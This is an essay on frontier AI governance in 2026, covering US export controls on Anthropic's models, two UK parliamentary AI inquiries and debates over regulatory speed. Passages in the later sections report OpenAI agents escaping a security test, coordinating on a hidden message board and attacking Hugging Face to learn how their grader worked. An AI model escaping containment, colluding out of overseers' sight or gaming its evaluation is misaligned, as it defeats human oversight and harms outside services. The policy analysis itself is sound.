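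Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order includes a clause that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and the usual clause that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

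The framework is weaker on paper than Biden's reporting duty because companies can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers as one way the framework could leave gaps, and notes that the order provided no new funding. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency, which is due to help run the tests, has lost about a third of its staff.

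Officials worked almost as fast as Biden's had. They launched a clearinghouse for sharing information about software vulnerabilities in mid-July, about two weeks late, and dated the framework 31 July, one day before the deadline. Much of the consultation was private. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the government as officials developed the order's approach. Over the same period, however, the company became the first target of a much less voluntary measure.

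### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

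Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China, and often follows them with a published rule. It had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

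Lutnick's legal case had two weak points. He relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to everyone, including Canadians and Germans. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, published by the department in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

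The government has arguments on its side. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might count if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick had restricted all use of the models, even for harmless answers. The government could also argue that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the same rules exempt a program's finished machine code when a company releases it to a foreigner in the United States, even though an expert can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code.

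On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. The two later analyses, written when Lutnick's reasoning was available, were more skeptical of that authority.

No court ruled on whether the controls were lawful during the 18 days they lasted. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Three days later, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether. Access returned on 1 July. A judge may dismiss a case once the disputed measure has ended, although courts sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur, as this one is. A short measure can therefore change an industry's behaviour without a court ever ruling on it.

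### Permission without a licence

OpenAI received no letter, but on 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

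Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps add up to licensing. He writes that the government now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without any explicit authority from Congress. This view is not confined to the left, as *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the programme a de facto and involuntary system of pre-approval.

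The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, was asked at a House hearing in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that firms now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported. A company that knows this will probably treat a request as an order. Still, "licensing" also implies an application, a standard and a decision that the applicant can appeal, and none of these was public.

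The administration showed the finished framework only to participating companies. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. Britain has a strong interest in the last question because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

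Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

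- The framework itself, which is seven pages long. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
- A draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages, which is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the programme.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared to use a model early. The government said these names came from confidential customer lists.

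Officials were clearing partners by 25 June, the date of the earliest message, more than a month before they finished the framework setting out the process. The list does not contradict the official who spoke to CNBC, because clearing a model's early users is not the same as approving its release, though the difference is small for a company that cannot launch more widely until the government is satisfied.

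### A real danger and an unexplained decision

One can read the events of June as a success for executive speed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If somebody had found a way to unlock those abilities in a public product, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. Sacks says that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Lutnick acted three days after the release, and within three weeks Anthropic had trained a better filter and promised the government earlier access, quicker warnings and computing power for tests. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown thinks the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence "has a factual basis". Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration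 might have done the same.

The controls were also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended for decisions made with little knowledge. Customers lost two products for less than three weeks, whereas some of the damage might have been permanent if officials were right about the risk and had done nothing.

But Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). After reviewing the report behind the letter, which came from researchers at Amazon, the company said that several weaker models sold to the public could do the same things. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the government has published nothing to rebut it. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler told the House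 that the government had made its own assessment and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. If both accounts are accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that its export officials considered too weak for public use.

Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, as they would an application for an export licence. Anthropic had spent months fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the controls. Some observers suspected a vendetta. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken that suspicion, because OpenAI was on good terms with the government. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic had received an order. Published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether the two companies deserved different treatment.

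Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for those criteria on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

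The episode also raises doubts about early access, the main idea of the June order. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that American and British officials had both examined Fable 5 before its launch. The government still learned of the weakness from another company after the release. Either the testers missed something serious or the weakness was not serious enough to justify a recall, and more early access alone would not settle which.

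The dispute is more about legal authority and fair process than speed. Anthropic said on the night of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and by a fair and open process. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. A writer for the defence policy publication War on the Rocks proposes a similar power, with written findings and strict time limits, and warns that judges may otherwise decide that Congress never gave the executive such power over AI. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simple threshold, so that companies would know whether the rules applied to them. Publishing a threshold would not have slowed anyone down after July, since the framework was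 already three months old when the government refused to release it.

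## A quick and a slow inquiry into AI in the same parliament

Britain has no general AI law, and two parliamentary committees asked for new legislation in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, took nearly 14 months to produce *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* 36 days after its first hearing. No MP sat on both committees when they reported, and both committees were trying to persuade the same ministers.

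The two inquiries are easier to compare than the cloning and embryo panels, which worked in different decades and countries. But the inquiries' subjects only partly overlapped. The rights committee asked whether the law protects people from AI already in use, while the business committee concentrated on the most capable models. The quick report also came second, so it could draw on earlier work by others.

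| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened** | 25 July 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| **Oral evidence** | Ten sessions | Three panels on the opening day |
| **Written evidence** | More than 70 submissions | No general call for evidence |
| **Agreed** | 9 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| **Published** | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| **Time taken** | 416 days | 36 days |
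| **Length before the conclusions** | 74 pages | 27 pages |
| **Government reply due** | 14 November 2026 | 18 January 2027 |

### How each committee gathered evidence

The rights committee cited wide public concern about AI as its reason for the slow inquiry, which no single event had prompted. The chair told an early hearing that the aim was to inform any legislation the government might propose. He also listed the committee's other work at the time, including a bill on crime and policing and inquiries into forced labour and the repression of exiles.

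The committee heard from academics, campaigners, lawyers, entrepreneurs, regulators and technology companies, and appointed Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, as its adviser. Some sessions had only one kind of witness. All four witnesses on 29 October 2025 came from campaigning organisations: Glitch, Amnesty International, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. They and other expert witnesses criticised the government's approach, which Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* summarises as deregulatory. In December the committee heard three legal specialists. It questioned Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, only at its last session, on 25 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*).

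The report came out 201 days after that session, so nearly half of the inquiry took place after its hearings had ended. Four of the eight members present at the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 17 December had left the committee by the time it published the report. Their replacements had to rely on transcripts for evidence that the earlier members had heard in person.

The business committee had a much more immediate trigger. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) cites a week of whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials. But the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, had planned a hearing on AI security before that week. Narayan (2026) wrote to him on 23 September to welcome the plan. Counted from that letter, the process took at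 least eight weeks.

On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, describing the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Senior officials and the AI Security Institute formed the last panel. In one day, the MPs could compare what insiders alleged, how the companies answered and what officials knew. According to Byrne, officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

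That choice of witnesses was efficient but narrow. Everyone on the three panels worked, or had worked, for a developer or the government. None represented workers, consumers or people whom an AI system had treated unfairly. The MPs published some written evidence, but the list of it fills one page of their report, compared with four in the rights committee's.

Neither result looks like industry capture, since both committees wanted binding duties that companies currently avoid. At the slow inquiry's last session, technology executives said they would welcome more consistent regulation across countries, but the committee asked for a British law without waiting for an international one. The quick inquiry gave the four developers a prominent place, but the MPs still recommended closing gaps in the government's powers over them. The former employees probably helped, because they could dispute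 the companies' accounts with inside knowledge.

### What the slow inquiry found

The rights committee concluded that British law does not protect people from harms that AI is already causing. It described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and police cameras that scan faces in public. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, or cannot find out how it reached its result, so they have little chance of challenging it.

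The committee believes much of the problem is that the law mostly applies when somebody puts an AI system to use. An employer or a police force therefore carries most of the responsibility, although the company that built the system knows far more about it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes due diligence duties along the whole supply chain. Anyone who designs, develops or deploys a system would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with stricter duties for those with more control and for graver risks.

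The committee also wanted a single independent regulator, set up by statute, to write codes of practice, take complaints, monitor harms and punish companies that break the rules. High-risk systems would need approval before anybody could supply or use them, and organisations would have to tell people when AI affects them significantly. The committee did not accept a "human in the loop" as a sufficient safeguard, since a person who merely approves a machine's decisions has not really made them.

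Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions in the report. Parliament would put broad principles into the Act and leave the details to codes that officials can update faster. This approach might have spared the EU some of the trouble it had with the fixed definitions and compute threshold in its AI Act.

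The committee's most drastic recommendation, which is also its least developed, is to ban the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, if they risked causing widespread and very serious harm. The ban would include systems able to escape human control. The discussion of prohibitions takes up little more than a page, and the committee left the exact list to a later public consultation, so a developer could not tell which models it would have to stop building. Ten evidence sessions produced a detailed account of how AI affects people's rights, but much less on how to decide which systems to ban.

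Alex Sobel, the committee's chair by then, said that "nowhere in the world" had an approach to AI regulation that was fit for purpose. Yet his committee suggested that the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for the new duties.

### What the quick inquiry found

The business committee organised its report around ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The table lists them beside the proposals and criticisms that the rights committee had highlighted two months earlier.

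| Gap named in the quick report | Related point in the rights committee's summaries |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Legal risk categories and banned uses |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Regulators cannot test systems before release |
| Independent checks on companies' safety claims | None |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Due diligence in design and development |
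| Evidence of safety before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Compulsory incident reporting | None |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Regulators cannot prevent a release |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None |
| Liability and redress | Responsibility for developers, remedies for individuals |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The power of access matters because the AI Security Institute can study a new model only if the developer agrees, and has no power to act if its findings differ from the company's. Compulsory incident reporting would inform the government of failures it might otherwise learn about from the press. A power to stop deployment would let it act on what it learned. The gap on irreversible release concerns open-weight models, since a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

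The committee proposed using five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the rights committee's due diligence duty. Both committees wanted to move responsibility towards developers. Because they had different members and mostly different witnesses, their agreement gives the idea more weight than either report could alone.

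The quick report seems sound as a list of missing powers. A few lawyers and officials can establish within weeks whether Britain has a law that compels incident reporting, but choosing between remedies takes longer. The committee covered all ten gaps in 14 pages and asked the government to work out how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Ministers who preferred delay could use that request to justify another review.

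The committee was also a little careless with its case for growth. It cited an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, then valued this at up to £38 billion a year, which is the top of the range. The bottom would be about £12 billion.

### How much the quick report borrowed

The business committee had been studying AI for months before October, having opened an inquiry into AI and the workforce on 14 April 2026. It cites evidence from the opening hearing for the claim that Britain could export AI testing services. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026) records the inquiry's last panel, on 8 July, when the committee still had its earlier name. Byrne and his colleagues questioned Narayan and two other ministers, ending at question 237. Most of the MPs therefore began the October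 hearing with some knowledge of the subject and of the minister's position.

Others had already found several of the ten gaps. Computer Weekly noted that in May 2024 the Commons science committee raised reports that developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in July 2026 that a regulator be able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The human rights committee made related criticisms in September.

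*AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter of 4 September in which Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked Narayan whether the rules on reporting AI incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The business committee therefore produced a well-timed compilation of ideas in 36 days, but other people had taken much longer to develop most of them. A committee starting from nothing could not expect to do as well in the same time.

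### What each inquiry missed

The slow inquiry stopped taking oral evidence before the incidents that shaped the quick one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and were looking for solutions to the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In August Meta reported that a mistake in a security firm's test had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service.

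A law that applies mainly when somebody deploys a system does little about harm that a model causes during testing. The rights committee's duties on developers might have covered such cases, but its summaries do not mention containment, incident reports or whistleblowers, all of which were on the quick inquiry's list.

The business committee gave two pages to digital rights, while the rights committee spent 13 on how AI affects human rights. The longer treatment matters because harm from dangerous models and harm to people's rights call for different evidence. A power to halt a dangerous model would not help a worker whom a mediocre program had wrongly flagged for discipline. That worker needs to know that software was involved, see the reasons and have somewhere to complain. Nobody at the October hearing was well placed to describe this kind of case, while the rights committee had heard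 from several organisations that deal with such cases.

### How well the findings have aged

Between the rights committee's last hearing and its report, time horizons would have grown about three and a half times at METR's November rate. Over the business committee's 36 days, they would have grown by about a quarter. The rights committee acknowledged that "no report can keep pace" with AI and said it might return to the subject.

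The committee's main conclusions, on rights and remedies, have nevertheless remained largely current, since clear remedies are as scarce in December as they were in February. Its description of who governs AI was more likely to go out of date, because a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office as the inquiry was ending and promoted Narayan to a post that attends Cabinet. The committee argued that its evidence was still relevant partly because Narayan remained in charge of the subject.

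The quick report was current when it came out, but the debate had moved on within a fortnight. By 30 November Byrne was telling the Prime Minister that the urgent question of the past month was companies' use of AI to improve AI without people in the process. The report covers controls on training and on the use of models inside a company, which are relevant to that question. But the danger had grown since the report came out. Burnham said that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

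### Reporting in instalments

*Guardrails for growth* is the first report of an inquiry with no planned end. The business committee will report on one part of the subject at a time, issue separate calls for evidence, and time its work around decisions by ministers, regulators and companies. It also plans to follow up its recommendations, which studies have found select committees are too slow to do. Alongside the report, it invited evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can secure while chairing the G20 in 2027.

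This lets the committee correct itself. If containment turns out to need different rules, the committee can say so in a few months and need not defend an old report. It can also start with what ministers are about to decide and leave harder questions for later. The *International AI Safety Report* made a similar change by adding short updates between editions.

The method also has drawbacks. Like short deadlines, a stream of separate calls for evidence favours organisations with staff to spare. Early reports set the terms for later ones, and the first dealt with security. A committee that picks its subjects from the news may keep postponing discrimination and redress, which rarely produce a sudden crisis. The inquiry must also end when Parliament dissolves for an election, because select committees lapse at that point.

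### What the government has said

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories feared that the silence reflected a wider neglect of human rights in the government's approach to AI. Privacy International, which had given evidence to the inquiry and signed the letter, wrote in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

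The business committee got a public response much sooner, though not a formal reply. On 30 November, 12 days after publication, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. He set out four principles: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, told him that these echoed many of the principles in the committee's report.

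The committee's report and Burnham's statement overlap, especially on incident reports and independent checks. But Burnham attributed his statement to the AI Security Institute, other leaders and his conversations with AI companies. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and the institute had written to him the day before. Byrne is also judging his own committee's influence. It seems more likely that the committee and the Prime Minister were responding to the same alarm, although a recent report by 11 MPs, seven of them from his own party, can only have made the statement easier to make.

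The principles are also weaker than the recommendations. The committee wanted statutory powers, while *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) plans for international agreement, new standards from the institute, and a request that companies be open. It also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, but no AI bill.

One possible exception is a clause that the government proposed adding to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, while the inquiry was under way. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the clause could close much of the gap on access to models. Ministers published it before the committee agreed its report, so the committee could not claim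 credit for it.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also argued that Britain can achieve little alone because American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

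The committee had made the same point about where the companies are based, and concluded that Britain needed both domestic powers and a convention. Reynolds is right that Britain has less leverage than the EU, which is a larger market, or California, where several leading developers are based. But refusing to legislate does not secure access either. In June the American government cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide for reasons unrelated to British law. His objection also applies to the government's own clause, which would cover foreign companies.

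Reynolds spoke six weeks before the reply to the business committee was due and more than three weeks after the deadline for the reply to the rights committee.

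## Which speed suits decisions about frontier AI

Reynolds was arguing over whether Britain should legislate on frontier AI at all. People who agree that governments must act still disagree about who should act and how quickly. Some would let ministers and agencies move at once. Others would deliberate first, leave new cases to the courts, or limit the technology to a pace at which society can learn about it. Still others would divide the work between a slow legislature and a quick regulator.

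### Acting at once

Supporters of executive speed compare the pace of AI development with the pace of legislation. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists delays of 435, 445 and 664 days for three American provisions on AI, and contrasts them with the gap of under 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But these provisions are poor evidence of how fast Congress would move in an emergency, because they concern human trafficking, training for government buyers and a research fellowship at the National Weather Service.

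The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a better example. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a security test, had set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the program that graded them worked. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Parliaments can rarely legislate that quickly, but no minister stepped in either. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from.

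Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied how often anybody stops an AI system that is doing harm. He had two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database, under rules he had fixed beforehand. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The obstacle depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, the practical means usually existed but nobody had clear legal authority to use them. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the means were mostly missing. An emergency power would therefore help against deepfakes, but not against a system built without a way to halt it. The 80% figure is probably too high, because the database leaves out systems that somebody stopped before they did any harm.

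On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, US House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill to fill both gaps. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. Legislators can evidently write a bill in days, but passing one is harder, and Congress had not done so by October.

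An executive that acts quickly also tends to choose measures it can adopt quickly. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, describes how the state's executive could create oversight teams and inventories of AI systems on its own, while only the legislature could give residents a right to sue. One person involved expected no legislation and so favoured an executive order. Officials could adopt the inventories quickly, and the public could see them. The right to sue needed careful definitions, and its value would be visible mainly after someone had been harmed.

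Fast executive decisions are not always cautious either. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. Five months later another federal department barred foreigners from two models three days after their release.

### Deliberating first

The pace of AI progress may be the wrong guide to how quickly governments should make decisions about AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects on society are limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by the speed of progress in AI. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. On this view, a government that spends a year taking evidence on AI in hospitals loses little, because hospitals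 are changing slowly too. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

However, they only partly support slow institutions. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake and think existing institutions need serious reform. They would treat the length of a clinical trial as a problem to work on, and presumably also the delay of a committee that takes 14 months because it meets once a week.

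The argument works best for harms that arise when organisations adopt AI, such as a hospital relying on a bad diagnostic tool or an employer replacing staff. It works badly for harms that don't depend on adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public had access to the system. Kapoor and colleagues answer that capable models will be widely available anyway, so society should rely on many defences and become more resilient instead of counting on models to behave well. That is sensible, but organisations would have to change to become more resilient. If hospitals and banks are slow to adopt AI, they may also be slow to repair their software against it.

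Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, makes a more political case for delay, arguing that democratic procedures often bring out risks that a rushed government misses. She contrasts the EU's long debate over its AI Act with China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false positives confined people who had no effective way to challenge them. The Chinese example supports a right of appeal more than a slow start, since a government could launch an app quickly and still let people contest its results. The EU example is mixed, because lawmakers did not properly cover general-purpose models until ChatGPT came out, which happened to be before they had finished the Act.

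Deliberation is better justified where people disagree about what matters, as they did over embryos. The Warnock committee could not have learned from more data how much protection an embryo deserves.

### Leaving new cases to general law

Dickinson, who would leave new technology to old general law, applies this approach to chatbots that make false accusations of crime. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under American defamation law, liability depends on who published a false statement and with what degree of fault, and the law has never required the defendant to have written the words personally. A company could therefore be liable if it designed its chatbot badly, or if it kept publishing a falsehood after learning of it and having the chance to correct it.

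A self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there presents a harder case, since nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or some interaction between them was at fault. Dickinson lists several ways in which courts could cope:

- Courts could impose strict liability, under which the maker pays without proof of fault.
- They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In the litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated, a judge let the claims go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software fault.
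- They could adopt the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's test, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines doing the same task.

This rests on a distinction between rules and standards. A posted speed limit is a rule because lawmakers settle its content in advance, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court settles its content afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a standard has the advantage when facts change faster than anyone can redraft a rule. The EU's compute threshold is the sort of rule Dickinson has in mind.

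He supports his case with the history of lifts. Minnesota required licensed lift attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. These laws look foolish now, but statutes of the same period also required safety clutches and automatic doors, as one of his footnotes records. Perez draws the opposite lesson from the railways. In 1893 Congress required interstate railway companies to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control the train's speed. Legislators have written both foolish and sensible specific rules for new machines.

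General law has two larger weaknesses for frontier AI. First, a developer cannot learn from a general standard how much testing is enough before a release until somebody has been hurt and has sued. Second, a company cannot lose more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. Dickinson thinks innovation should proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. That is reasonable when the first harm is libel against a mayor, but not when it might be an epidemic.

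### Holding the technology to the speed of learning

All these approaches take the pace of AI as given. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) treat it as something a regulator can set.

In their model, a technology's level, *l*, is how far a firm has developed or deployed it. The level can rise but never fall. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Society gains more as the level rises if the technology is good, and loses more if it is bad.

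People can learn what a new technology does by scaling it up, which reveals effects that a small trial would miss. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear whatever the scale. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful with no way to reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

A firm chooses the level, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's payoff is

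*u* = *g*(*v*)

where *g* is an increasing, convex function with *g*(0) = 0. In plain terms, the firm cares more about gains relative to losses than society does, either because it captures an unusual share of the gains or because other people bear part of the harm.

Suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and that the chance of its being good is 40%. Society should expect to lose 2 by taking the step (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10). If the firm receives the full gain but bears only half of any loss, it expects to gain 1 (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5), so it goes ahead. But if a short wait would reveal whether the technology is good, society could take the step only in that case and expect to gain 4 (0.4 × 10), less any loss from the delay.

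Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the technology's level in each period. A firm pays no penalty below the cap and an unlimited one above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. The cap rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this limit gives society the best possible guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm secretly knows and however strongly it favours gains over losses. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee society more than it would get that way. Under the limit, society never gets less than this. A firm that moves as fast as the limit allows is following the regulator's preferred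 path. A firm that moves more slowly must have learned something worrying or value the chance to stop later. Since the firm minds losses less than society does, anything that slows it down is also good enough reason for society to go slowly.

The second theorem assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. Among policies that offer this guarantee, the speed limit is then the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. For example, a scheme that also paid the firm to continue towards the cap might offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better by cancelling the payments, because without them a firm with bad news would stop early.

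The guarantee concerns the worst case, and some other policy might do better on average. It also depends on strong assumptions: there is one firm, with no rivals at home or abroad; the regulator can see exactly how far the firm has gone and can enforce the cap without fail; the firm is never more cautious than society; and scale is irreversible. The last assumption is true of published model weights but less true of a model that a company runs on its own computers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to "democratic deliberation" to settle where to put the limits, who decides and how to enforce them. They also call the 2023 open letter that demanded a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, arguing that stronger AI had not yet caused significant harm. They wrote that in a version dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack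 on Hugging Face.

The model is still useful for thinking about inquiries. Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns from it, so a pause without tests, published evidence or hearings would deprive society of the technology's benefits and teach it little. The regulator can also adjust the cap only as fast as its knowledge grows.

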